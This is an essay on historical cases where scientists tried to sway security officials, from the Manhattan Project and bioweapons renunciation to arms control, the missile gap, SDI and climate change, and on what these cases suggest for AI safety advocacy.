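An Army intelligence report of August 1940, quoted in The New York Review of Books, advised against employing either Fermi or Szilard on secret work. Its author thought Fermi was a fascist, although Fermi had left Italy because his wife was Jewish. The author had also heard that Szilard was "very pro-German".

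### The British calculation

Nobody knew how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, or how much work it took to separate each kilogram of this rare form from ordinary uranium, and the bomb's cost depended on both. In May 1939 a French physicist estimated that a bomb would need 44 tons of uranium, or 13 tons with a casing to reflect neutrons back inwards. Military officials had little reason to consider a bomb that large.

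In early 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in exile in Britain, recalculated the critical mass for nearly pure uranium-235 and fast neutrons and got a pound or two. The true figure is much higher, but their error was much smaller than the earlier one, and their estimate put the bomb within reach of a rich country. They wrote secretly to the British government, arguing that because no shelter could protect people from such a weapon, the best answer to a German bomb was the threat of a British one. They urged that work begin at once, even if Britain never meant to attack with the bomb.

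The government set up an expert group, the MAUD Committee, which reported in July 1941 that 10 kilograms of uranium would make a bomb equal to about 3,600 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb used five or six times as much uranium and was about four times as powerful, so the estimate was close enough for planning. The committee badly underestimated the cost. It expected a plant able to make ten bombs a year to cost $20 million, but the American plants for the uranium bomb cost more than forty times that.

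Briggs filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. When he discovered what Briggs had done, he took the findings directly to Ernest Lawrence, a leading American physicist, and the two pressed the case in Washington. In October 1941 Roosevelt fully backed the work, and in September 1942 the army put General Leslie Groves in charge of the Manhattan Project. Ord puts the project's peak workforce at about 125,000.

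### How much the outreach caused

Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, concludes that it isn't clear the outcome would have been very different without Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others. By early 1941, the committee he set up in response to the letter had decided that atomic bombs were possible in theory but not likely soon. Wellerstein doubts that the United States would have had a bomb ready by the summer of 1945 if the matter had rested there. The push to go further came from Britain. *Dawn of a Thousand Sun*, an essay in counterfactual history, makes the opposite case, describing the letter as the start of a slow chain reaction that ended at Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

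The three years of slow progress support Wellerstein's view. A defender of the letter can reply that it led to funding for some early experiments and gave physicists a recognised place to take their results. Ord thinks Szilard did more than anyone to involve the American government, but still describes the commitment Szilard won as quite limited.

The British finding and the scientists' outreach worked together. Frisch and Peierls were worried scientists who wrote to the British government, and Oliphant, who worked in Britain, lobbied American officials. Outreach mattered a great deal in 1940 and 1941. It worked because the scientists could now estimate how much uranium a bomb would need and what it would cost, which gave officials a project they could order instead of only an alarming possibility.

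Ord treats the five wartime programmes as a kind of natural experiment, which helps separate the effect of a warning from that of other factors.

| Country | Who raised the bomb with the state | What the state did |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Szilard and Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939 | Ran a small committee, then a crash programme |
| Britain | Frisch and Peierls wrote to officials in 1940 | Commissioned the MAUD report, then joined the American effort |
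| Germany | Two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the army in 1939 | Began early, then gave up on a wartime bomb in 1942 |
| Soviet Union | The physicist Georgi Flerov wrote to Stalin in 1942 | Kept a small project until Hiroshima, then ran a crash programme |
| Japan | An army officer ordered a study in 1940 | Employed about 100 researchers |

Flerov's letter, which *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* sets beside Einstein's, shows that Szilard's approach to the government depended little on him in particular. Scientists approached the state in four of the five countries, and in Japan an officer acted without waiting for them. Only the United States went on to a crash programme during the war. It had money to spare, was not being bombed, and had the British calculation.

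The United States would probably have had its bomb at about the same time without Szilard's letter. Ord thinks that without the British work, it very likely would not have had one before the war ended. A peacetime Congress might then have balked at the cost, and the bomb could have been delayed by years. In the break-even calculation, the letter added little to the chance of a crash programme, while the Frisch–Peierls memorandum and Oliphant's visit added a lot.

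Szilard may have done more to hinder a German bomb by campaigning for secrecy among scientists. He talked a colleague out of publishing the idea behind the plutonium bomb, and he persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite worked well in a reactor. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly, so they relied on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord cautions, however, that Soviet physicists did publish accurate figures for graphite in a prominent journal, and the Germans seem not to have noticed.

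### The German bomb that wasn't

The fear of Germany was reasonable in 1939. Germany had Hahn, Werner Heisenberg and an army project. It could also have afforded a bomb program, since it later spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. But it had driven out many of its best physicists, and its officials concluded in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. They kept a small reactor project going, but it never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

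American and British officials did not know this. Ord finds it puzzling that they spied so little on the German programme, which was their main reason for having their own. After Fermi's team ran the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, some scientists who knew little about the German programme feared that Germany had been running a reactor for years and might be storing radioactive material to poison Allied food. By the middle of 1943, this fear had led them to begin theoretical work on such a weapon themselves, within the bomb programme. They dropped it after further analysis.

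Better evidence came only in November 1944, when an American intelligence mission following the Allied armies across Europe found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. By then the Manhattan Project was well past its peak employment, and about half of the American programme's wartime spending occurred in 1944.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, left at the end of 1944. He had joined because he thought only the threat of an Allied bomb could stop Hitler from using one, and once he learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, he saw no reason to stay. People usually describe him as the only scientist to leave the project on grounds of conscience. He later recalled Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Some of the colleagues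 who stayed told him they wanted to see whether the physics worked, others said the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few said leaving might damage their careers.

Futerman claims that security officials do not slow down even with a comfortable lead. The Manhattan Project provides some evidence for this, since officials learned in the winter of 1944 that Germany was far behind and carried on. The evidence is imperfect because the United States was still fighting Japan, and military planners had discussed a Japanese target as early as May 1943. Still, the original reason for the project had disappeared, and almost nobody with authority asked whether to continue, which is roughly what one would expect from Rendall's account of lock-in.

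Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail. Ord still thinks that racing was a sensible way to make sure Hitler did not have the only bomb, although signs of American work slightly sped up the German programme. He also doubts that better intelligence would simply have calmed both sides. Before 1942, accurate news of the German effort would probably have hurried the Americans, and if German officials had learned how large the American effort was in 1942, they would very likely have expanded theirs.

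### Advice that nobody had to take

The scientists lost their say over policy almost as soon as they won approval for their programme. When Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief science administrator, brought him the British findings in October 1941, he mentioned that British scientists also advised on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt reserved that question for a small political committee, and Bush told the atomic scientists not to consider or suggest policy. Groves later divided the work into compartments, so that most people knew only what their own task required. This guarded against spies, but it also left few of the staff knowing enough to object.

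Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, came closest to changing policy from outside. In 1944 he urged Roosevelt to tell the Soviets about the bomb before using it, hoping to bring them into a shared system of control. Ord says Bohr convinced Roosevelt but Winston Churchill blocked the idea. If Roosevelt was convinced, he had changed his mind by September 1944, when he and Churchill signed a note that ruled out telling the world about the bomb and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities. By then, Soviet spies had been sending home British and American atomic secrets for three years.

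Szilard tried again in March 1945. In a memorandum for Roosevelt, which CERN Courier quotes, he wrote that people were thinking mostly about using the bomb in the present war, but that its role in later years would matter far more and might leave the United States worse off. Einstein wrote him a letter of introduction. In it, Einstein worried about how little contact there was between the scientists and the cabinet members who made policy, a point Lisa Jardine highlights in a lecture that *Counterfactual Bomb* excerpts. Roosevelt died in April, before Szilard could see him.

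In June 1945 a group at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, sent a report to the War Department. They argued that American secrecy could not last more than a few years, since other countries had physicists and uranium. They warned that if the United States destroyed a city without warning, it would lose the trust it needed for an agreement to control the weapon, and an arms race would begin. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of observers from many countries.

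Officials had already asked Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton, four scientists with access to policymakers, whether a demonstration could end the war. The four reported that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use, and they claimed no special competence on political questions.

On 17 July Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the detailed terms of surrender and refused them, and to weigh the danger of an arms race. The petition never reached Truman, and according to Ord its main effect was that Groves moved against Szilard and dismissed many of the signatories. James Byrnes, who became secretary of state that summer, had already told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for the two billion dollars spent on the project.

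Ord thinks shutting the scientists out was a large mistake, because they had thought much harder than the politicians about the long-term danger. In a report that Langosco (2022) reviews in *Linkpost*, Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis draw the bleaker lesson that only the person who makes decisions can reliably affect them. Langosco is willing to believe only that anyone who wants influence needs to understand the institution well. Even that is a demanding standard, and I doubt that Szilard's main problem was a lack of such understanding.

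### Civilian control

Hiroshima ended the secrecy that had kept most of the scientists quiet. Groves had commissioned a public account of the project, the Smyth Report, to show what people could and couldn't discuss, and the government released it on 12 August 1945. In October the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers help run atomic energy and set heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos went to Washington to oppose it. They founded a federation, briefed senators and talked to reporters. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December, and Truman came to support it. On 1 August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which put five civilian commissioners in charge.

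The scientists won less than they had hoped. Their campaign changed who ran the programme but did very little to limit its size. After news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, Congress tightened the secrecy rules so far that they stopped nuclear information going even to Britain, and it gave the armed services a formal liaison committee. The civilian commission went on to build bombs, and by 1960 the United States had more than 18,000 nuclear warheads.

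Even so, this was the scientists' clearest policy victory, and they won it in Congress and the newspapers after their private memoranda had failed. That supports Futerman's preference for ordinary politics. But the scientists had advantages that AI safety advocates lack. The public had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and the people asking for civilian control had built the bomb.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal plan and Baruch's changes

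*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) begins its survey of proposals for international control with Bohr's in July 1944 and a memorandum by Bush and James Conant that September. The most developed plan came in March 1946 from a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and its panel of advisers. Groves sat on the committee. David Lilienthal chaired the panel, and Oppenheimer was its main thinker.

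A country can use the same mines and enrichment plants for power stations or bombs, so an inspector who finds a plant still has to guess what its owner intends. The advisers therefore proposed that an international authority own or control the uranium mines and carry out all the dangerous steps itself, leaving only the safe ones to individual countries. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. The authority would spread its own plants among many countries, so that a government that seized those on its territory would gain no great lead, and other countries would have perhaps a year's warning before it had bombs.

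Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan at the United Nations. Baruch thought that a treaty without punishment would deceive the public. He added penalties for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape them. Acheson feared that this would guarantee a Soviet refusal. Removing the veto would also have achieved little, since punishing a great power would have meant war whether or not it had a veto.

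Baruch presented his version on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, then hold talks about control. He rejected any change to the veto. Under Baruch's plan the Soviet Union would open its territory and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs, and the new authority would probably have a Western majority. Gromyko's plan required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviets were doing, and neither government would go first. In July, with the talks under way, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll.

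The UN commission approved the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviets could still block it in the Security Council. They tested their own bomb in August 1949.

### Would Stalin have accepted anything?

Sears treats these years as a case in which the great powers briefly considered protecting humanity, then chose to protect themselves from each other. American leaders wanted to keep their monopoly on the bomb until they felt safe, Soviet leaders wanted to end it, and each side's caution confirmed the other's suspicions. On this reading, a better offer to the Soviets might have helped, especially an earlier one of the kind Bohr wanted.

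The rival view is that Stalin would have refused any plan. He set up a crash programme under his secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, two weeks after Hiroshima, months before anyone offered him a plan. His closed state could hardly tolerate foreign inspectors at its mines. There is no good evidence that he ever considered forgoing the bomb.

The second view seems more likely to be right about 1946. It is less certain about 1944, because by 1946 the Allies had given Stalin reasons to distrust them. His spies had told him that the Allies were building the bomb without him and, in early 1945, that they were buying up the world's uranium. Ord thinks Bohr's plan had little downside, given how much the Soviets already knew, but he doesn't claim it would have prevented the Cold War.

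Stalin's refusal would not refute Sears's theory, which requires all the great powers to agree and can treat Moscow's fear of Washington as national securitisation too. It is a bigger problem for Futerman's argument. If the Soviet government would have raced whatever Americans said, better language in Washington could not have produced an agreement, though it might still have led to a smaller American arsenal or a slower race. The failed effort does support outreach in one respect, because within a year of the bomb's first use, scientists and officials working together inside the State Department wrote a serious plan for giving up the most powerful weapon in the world.

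### Carrying the case over to AI

Analogies with the bomb are common in American AI policy. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites the energy secretary, Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. She thinks analysts have paid too little attention to what the comparison implies about command, safety and the Manhattan Project itself. She finds it partly useful for thinking about command, because an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually help people harm millions. But no government ever released a bomb for the public to use and improve. She wants the government to have space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and a race would take these away.

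Ord also warns against assuming that AI will follow the same course as the bomb. The Manhattan Project began during a total war, when a project costing about nine days of American military spending needed little justification. A president who wanted a crash programme for AI today would have to justify it in peacetime, which should make it harder to start, though fear of China could partly offset that difficulty.

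The role of the state differs more. An article in the newspaper Mint points out that the American government started the bomb project and oversaw all of it, whereas private companies are building AI. In 1939, nobody would have built a bomb for some years without government action, so a scientist could hope to delay it by keeping quiet. AI companies will carry on even if safety advocates say nothing to the government. Einstein's regret is therefore a weaker argument against outreach on AI than it first appears, though it still applies to anyone who would start a state project because a rival is supposedly ahead.

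The atomic bomb programme may be a good guide to how well secrecy would work for AI. Soviet spies obtained thousands of pages from the British and American programmes, which by common estimates saved Soviet scientists one or two years. The secrecy was itself revealing, since Soviet physicists noticed when well-known Americans stopped appearing in the journals. Ord expects that an AI project as well guarded as Los Alamos would still lose its key ideas within about two months to two years. A government that raced ahead, planning to use its lead for safety work at the end, might have no lead left by then.

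The physicists also faced a danger resembling loss of control. In 1942 Edward Teller noticed that the heat of an atomic explosion might set off an unstoppable reaction in the air or the oceans. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to tell Compton, who later recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to run that risk. The team redid the calculations and satisfied themselves that it could not happen. They were right, but only a few people who badly wanted the bomb had checked, and secrecy ruled out any outside review. Ord compares this with the Castle Bravo test of 1954, when Los Alamos scientists misjudged how one form of lithium would behave and the bomb exploded with three times the predicted force. He suggests that the wartime project should have had a separate team to check the work and another to argue against going ahead.

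Once Teller's worry was settled, the government that built the bomb first could expect to control it. Nobody can promise that about superintelligence. If people cannot control it, a government could win the race and still lose everything it was racing to protect. That makes an AI Manhattan Project more dangerous than the original, but it also gives advocates an argument that Franck and Szilard never had. They had to ask officials to give up a working weapon for the sake of a future agreement, while AI safety advocates can argue that the government that builds superintelligence may be unable to control it.

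## Other threats: when security officials chose restraint and when they raced

In November 1969, President Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for any other country to do the same. This decision is the best historical case for outreach to security officials, because a scientist had lobbied for it inside the government for years and nearly every agency ended up agreeing with him. It also led to a treaty that the Soviet Union violated on an enormous scale.

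### Meselson and the cheap weapon

In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson recalls that the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency hired him in the summer of 1963 to work on nuclear weapons in Europe. He knew nothing about them, so he asked to study chemical and biological weapons instead. At Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons centre, a colonel showed him a building about seven stories high with fake windows, where the army made anthrax spores in a 10,000-gallon reactor. When Meselson asked why, the colonel said anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

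Meselson thought the best reason for the United States to stop developing biological weapons was to protect its own military advantage. Few countries could afford nuclear weapons, which suited the United States. If American scientists showed the world how to kill as many people for very little money, the country would lose that advantage. An official could accept this argument on the basis of American interests alone.

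For several years his efforts had no effect. The agency's director asked the White House to look into it, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, replied that he was too busy. Interest grew only when West Germany's defence minister asked for authority to use the American chemical weapons stored in his country. That request went straight to cabinet level, and people began reading Meselson's papers. Meselson also campaigned in public and, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012), encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against developing biological weapons.

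Then Nixon won the 1968 election and chose Henry Kissinger as his national security adviser. Kissinger's office at Harvard was next to Meselson's laboratory, and the two had become friends. They ran into each other at Boston airport, where Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers. He also gave Kissinger *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space. Kissinger passed it to Nixon and later said it had made a big impression.

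### The 1969 review

The formal review began with the defence secretary, Melvin Laird. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) describes his memorandum of 30 April 1969, in which he asked for a study because he expected growing criticism of the weapons, which the Vietnam War had already made unpopular. Kissinger's staff agreed, and the study started in May. The Pentagon was late with its own contribution, although Laird wrote that he was "most interested" in the study he had requested, in a note on a memorandum listed in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

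In a summary for a meeting on 30 October, National Security Council staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". Their effects were hard to predict or confine. Retaliating with them would take effect too late, because disease takes time to spread, and would probably add nothing in an all-out nuclear war. The staff also noted that virtually any industrial nation could produce the weapons.

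The officials had four options: keep a full arsenal, keep only weapons that incapacitate, keep research on both attack and defence, or keep research on defence alone. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the last option, the only one that would let the United States back a British draft treaty.

The Joint Chiefs had little to lose. Meselson explains that the army command at Fort Detrick could invent weapons but needed one of the armed services to buy them, and none was eager. Commanders need to know how many aircraft to send, which depends on the dose that makes a person ill. The army did establish that dose for tularemia, or rabbit fever, by infecting hundreds of Seventh-day Adventist volunteers and then treating them with penicillin. As far as Meselson knows, the Air Force still didn't buy the weapon.

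Nixon announced his decision on 25 November. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), he spoke of global epidemics and said mankind carried "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". The written version, the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), was more guarded. In it, he promised that restraint would not leave the country vulnerable to surprise, because the intelligence agencies would keep watching other countries' programmes. The classified order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), limited American work to defence but still allowed any research on offensive uses that defence required.

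Meselson may not have changed this decision much. Laird had asked for the review, the president's science advisers had independently recommended renunciation, and nearly every agency agreed. Meselson's influence is easier to see in the February 1970 decision on toxins, which are poisons that living things make and chemists can sometimes synthesize. The Joint Chiefs wanted to count them as chemical weapons and keep them, while the State Department wanted to give them up. Kissinger proposed a compromise that would ban toxins from living organisms and permit synthetic ones.

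Meselson sent Kissinger a paper arguing for a complete ban. Most of it was technical, but in a section on the president's authority and credibility, he borrowed a question from a *Washington Post* editorial: how could a president renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism? Nixon chose the complete ban. Meselson recalled that Kissinger, a friend, later told him this section was the only part that mattered to the president. That account is secondhand, but Nixon did pass over his own adviser's compromise, apparently because of an outsider's memo.

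Meselson advises people working on other weapons to go to the top, though he isn't sure he could have done so without knowing Kissinger. He wrote mostly for private circulation, because he worried that articles about how terrible biological weapons are might give someone the idea of making them.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Soviet Union at first objected to Britain's proposal to ban biological weapons separately from chemical ones. It reversed its position in March 1971, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, and the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts that August. Countries began signing the convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. Its members promised not to make or keep the weapons, but the convention gave nobody the right to inspect a suspicious laboratory.

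A former Soviet negotiator later told Meselson that treaties of this kind are useful because governments usually decide on weapons programmes in committee, and a treaty gives someone from the foreign ministry a reason to ask what will happen if the other side finds out. The argument is sensible, but the Soviet government went ahead with its weapons programme despite having signed the convention.

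The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes a programme that was expanding massively at the time of the signing. It became by far the largest any country has run, and it continued in Russia at least into the 1990s. In 1973 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. It had some forty research and production facilities, according to the Federation's *Biopreparat*. In 1979 an accident at a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax over part of the city and killed at least 66 people.

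American intelligence may have made this worse. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports on a history of the Soviet programme by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who suggest that American operatives spread false stories about a secret American programme that had survived Nixon's order. The Soviets appear to have believed them and increased their production of anthrax. The CIA also violated the order by keeping a small stock of biological agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax. A Senate committee exposed this in 1975, and Wampler thinks such revelations probably helped to motivate the Soviet programme, though they came too late to explain why the expansion began.

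Diplomats later tried to add inspections. Meselson, who joined the American delegation at one meeting, blames the drug industry's trade association, which assumed that factory visits would harm its members. The head of Merck told Meselson he would have welcomed the visits, but nobody had asked. In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft rules because it doubted that anyone could verify compliance and wanted to protect commercial secrets and its own defensive research.

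### What this does to the case against the security frame

The American decision shows that security officials do not always respond to a danger by racing. American officials studied a weapon, concluded that the country was better off without it, and gave it up while they still suspected the Soviet Union of having one. Nixon spoke in public of protecting mankind, but inside the government the argument was about American interests.

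Futerman's narrower claim is more defensible, because it makes an exception for threats from the technology itself, and Meselson's argument falls under that exception. Soviet officials who believed the United States was cheating built more weapons, which fits Futerman's view well. Sears's judgment of at least partial success seems fair for the United States but generous for the Soviet Union.

The American decision may be hard to repeat for AI, because officials in 1969 gave up something the armed services hardly wanted, and AI is useful to almost every part of a modern military. The point about cheapness applies better to AI. Training a leading model costs a great deal, but anyone who steals the weights gets the result for very little, so a government that pays to advance AI may also be paying for its enemies' AI. A security official could accept this and conclude only that the weights need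 better protection.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

Officials can also make a weapon safer while keeping it. In the late 1950s the United States was stationing thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, many of them for allied forces to use in a war. American law required the weapons to stay in American custody, but in practice this could mean very little. In 1960 members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases with Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist. Agnew was horrified to find allied aircraft loaded with American bombs and ready to fly, with only one American sentry to stop anyone from taking off.

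Fred Iklé and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, which advised the Air Force, had already warned in 1958 that an accident or a disturbed officer might set off a nuclear weapon, and had discussed combination locks as a remedy. Agnew took the problem to engineers at the Sandia laboratory, who built a device to show the committee. The device, which became known as a permissive action link, keeps a weapon from working until someone enters a code held by higher command. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

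Some commanders worried that a lock would jam or that the code would arrive too late. Advocates could answer that the locks took no weapons away and gave the president and his generals surer control over them. The United States could install the locks without Moscow's agreement and would benefit even if the Soviets did nothing. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech, and he hoped the Soviets would take similar precautions.

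Officials were much less willing to accept locks that might weaken deterrence. The navy kept these locks off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War, because a submarine might lose contact with Washington during the attack it was supposed to answer. The locks may also have helped the arsenal grow, because keeping 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe was easier to justify once they were harder to misuse. If advocates get the safeguards they want on military AI, the military could use more of it as a result.

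### The experts behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Restraint on missile defence required Soviet agreement. The case for restraint began around 1960, when a group of American strategists and scientists, many of them at RAND, Harvard or MIT, made the counterintuitive argument that two nuclear powers were safer if neither could protect itself. If one side builds a defence that can stop half of the other's missiles, the other can restore its deterrent by doubling its missiles, leaving both sides poorer and no safer. In a crisis, the defended side may also be tempted to strike first, hoping that its defence can stop whatever missiles the enemy has left.

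Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) traces how this idea reached government. Adler treats the strategists as an epistemic community, a network of experts who share a body of knowledge and a view of what policy should follow from it. Several took posts under Kennedy, where they could put the idea into budgets and negotiating positions. Others explained it to Soviet scientists at private meetings such as the Pugwash conferences. The Soviet leadership took longer to persuade. When Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, made the case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in 1967, Kosygin was indignant and said that defence was moral and attack was not.

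Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defensive sites with 100 interceptors apiece. Satellites could detect the large radars such a system needs, so neither side had to admit inspectors. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

Adler argues that nothing about nuclear weapons made this outcome inevitable, and that the experts gave the two governments an understanding of the problem they would otherwise have lacked. There are rival explanations. Missile defence was expensive and worked badly. People near Boston, Chicago and Seattle objected when the army planned to put interceptors near their homes, and in 1969 the next version went ahead only after the vice president broke a tie in the Senate. Soviet leaders had reason to fear that the Americans would build the better system. These pressures explain why both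 governments wanted a way out. The experts had spent more than a decade preparing one, in terms that a general could accept.

The same circle was involved in the biological weapons case. Paul Doty, the chemist who got Meselson his job in 1963, was active in Pugwash. Morton Halperin, who wrote one of the founding books on arms control with Thomas Schelling, was on Kissinger's staff in 1969 and supported the review. Meselson had also attended Kissinger's arms control seminar. These people had spent years among officials, so they already knew whom to ask when they wanted something specific.

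The treaty's benefits were limited. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so both countries added thousands of warheads during the 1970s.

### A race against four missiles

Outside experts have also helped start a race. In 1957 President Eisenhower asked a panel under Rowan Gaither to study shelters against nuclear attack. The panel widened its task, and after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October, it gave Eisenhower a frightening report on Soviet missiles. It urged him to spend tens of billions of dollars on missiles and shelters. Eisenhower was sceptical, partly because photographs from U-2 spy planes had shown little sign of a large Soviet force, but he could not publish the photographs. The report leaked, and Democrats began to speak of a "missile gap".

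In 1958 American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960 and won. By September 1961 new reconnaissance satellites had brought the estimate down to between 10 and 25 launchers, and historians now put the real number at about four, well behind the United States.

*Why policy makers should beware claims of new "arms races"* (Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, 2022) uses this episode and the wartime fear of a German bomb to show how easily officials believe in a race that nobody else is running. The aftermath is more worrying for outreach, because the Kennedy administration went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles even after learning that it was ahead. By one well-known account, McNamara said that 950 was the smallest number he could safely take to Congress. The Air Force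 had asked for many more.

This supports Futerman's claim that a comfortable lead does not make security officials slow down. By 1961 the armed services had plans, the manufacturers had contracts, and a president had won an election by promising to catch up. Soviet leaders, who knew how far behind they were, put missiles in Cuba the next year, partly to close the gap. But Eisenhower had resisted the panic for three years, because he had better evidence than his critics and, as a former general, enough military standing to ignore them.

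### Teller and the Strategic Defense Initiative

Edward Teller, who had worried in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, became one of the most successful scientific lobbyists of the Cold War and opposed most arms control. In September 1982 he met President Reagan and promoted the X-ray laser, a device that would use a nuclear explosion to power beams to destroy missiles in flight. On 23 March 1983 Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, cost about $30 billion over the next decade and never produced the shield Reagan had described.

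Teller was only part of the cause. Reagan had long disliked relying on the threat of retaliation, and the Joint Chiefs had spoken favourably of missile defence at a meeting in February. But Teller helped convince Reagan that the technology was close. In December 1983 Teller told the White House science adviser that the X-ray laser was entering its engineering phase. Roy Woodruff, who ran the X-ray laser work at the Livermore laboratory, thought this was badly wrong and drafted a correction, but the laboratory's director would not let him send it. Futerman, drawing on Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's *Merchants of Doubt*, adds that Teller helped spread false claims about Soviet capabilities.

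Woodruff's experience shows that a scientist who reaches the president through personal connections may face no competent critic, and that secrecy keeps most people who could correct him from knowing what he said. Meselson used similar access and was right about anthrax, but it would have worked almost as well for someone who was wrong.

The effect of Reagan's missile defence programme on restraint is still disputed. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, discussed eliminating all their nuclear weapons. The talks broke down because Gorbachev wanted to confine missile defence research to the laboratory and Reagan refused. Reagan's admirers argue that the programme put pressure on the Soviets to negotiate. The two sides did agree to scrap their intermediate-range missiles a year later, after Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to missile defence.

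### Generals and climate change

Climate change is a test case for outreach about a danger that no army can use as a weapon. In 2007 the research organisation CNA published a report by 11 retired American generals and admirals, who called climate change a "threat multiplier" that would worsen instability in poor and fragile countries. Sherri Goodman, a former Pentagon official, had brought them together. The hope was that conservatives who distrusted environmentalists would listen to military officers.

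The officers did get results inside the Pentagon. Congress told it to consider climate change in its planning, and the 2010 defence strategy review did so. In 2017 a Republican Congress passed a defence law that called climate change a direct threat to national security and asked which bases were most at risk. Forty-six House Republicans had helped defeat an attempt to remove that passage, and President Trump signed the law.

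Almost all of this concerned adaptation, such as protecting bases from floods. The officers' warnings did not bring a national limit on emissions. A bill to cap them passed the House in 2009 but did not pass the Senate, although veterans and a retired Republican senator, John Warner, had campaigned for it on security grounds. McKenzie's thesis, *The Ultimate Collective Problem: Why National Security Can't Solve Global Climate Change* (2017), examines whether an appeal to security can remove the veto of domestic opponents, above all the energy industry.

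One difficulty is that governments also treat power stations and fuel supplies as matters of national security. When Trump took office in January 2025, he declared a national energy emergency, partly on security grounds, to produce more energy, including oil, gas and coal. Despite eighteen years of outreach, his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then set about removing climate work from the Pentagon.

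However, outreach to security officials about climate change did not start a race, because no country stood to gain by warming the planet first. A general who took climate change seriously had no reason to want more of it, and the worst result of the outreach was that it achieved little.

### What separates the cases

| Case | Who approached whom | What they asked for | What officials gained from restraint | Result |
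|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Meselson wrote papers for Kissinger | An end to germ and toxin weapons | Fewer cheap weapons in the world, less criticism, almost no military loss | The US renounced them; the Soviets signed a treaty and secretly expanded |
| Permissive action links | RAND analysts and Agnew warned the Air Force and Congress | Coded locks | Firmer control of their own weapons | Locks in Europe; none on submarine missiles in the Cold War |
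| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Arms control experts joined the government and met Soviet scientists | Limits on missile defence | Savings, and less need to match the rival | Defences stayed small for 30 years; warheads multiplied |
| Missile gap | The Gaither panel reported to Eisenhower | More missiles, and shelters | Savings, but the blame if the gap proved real | A build-up that continued after the gap vanished |
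| Strategic Defense Initiative | Teller lobbied Reagan | Money for missile defence | A possible arms deal, at the price of a programme Reagan believed in | About $30 billion spent and no shield |
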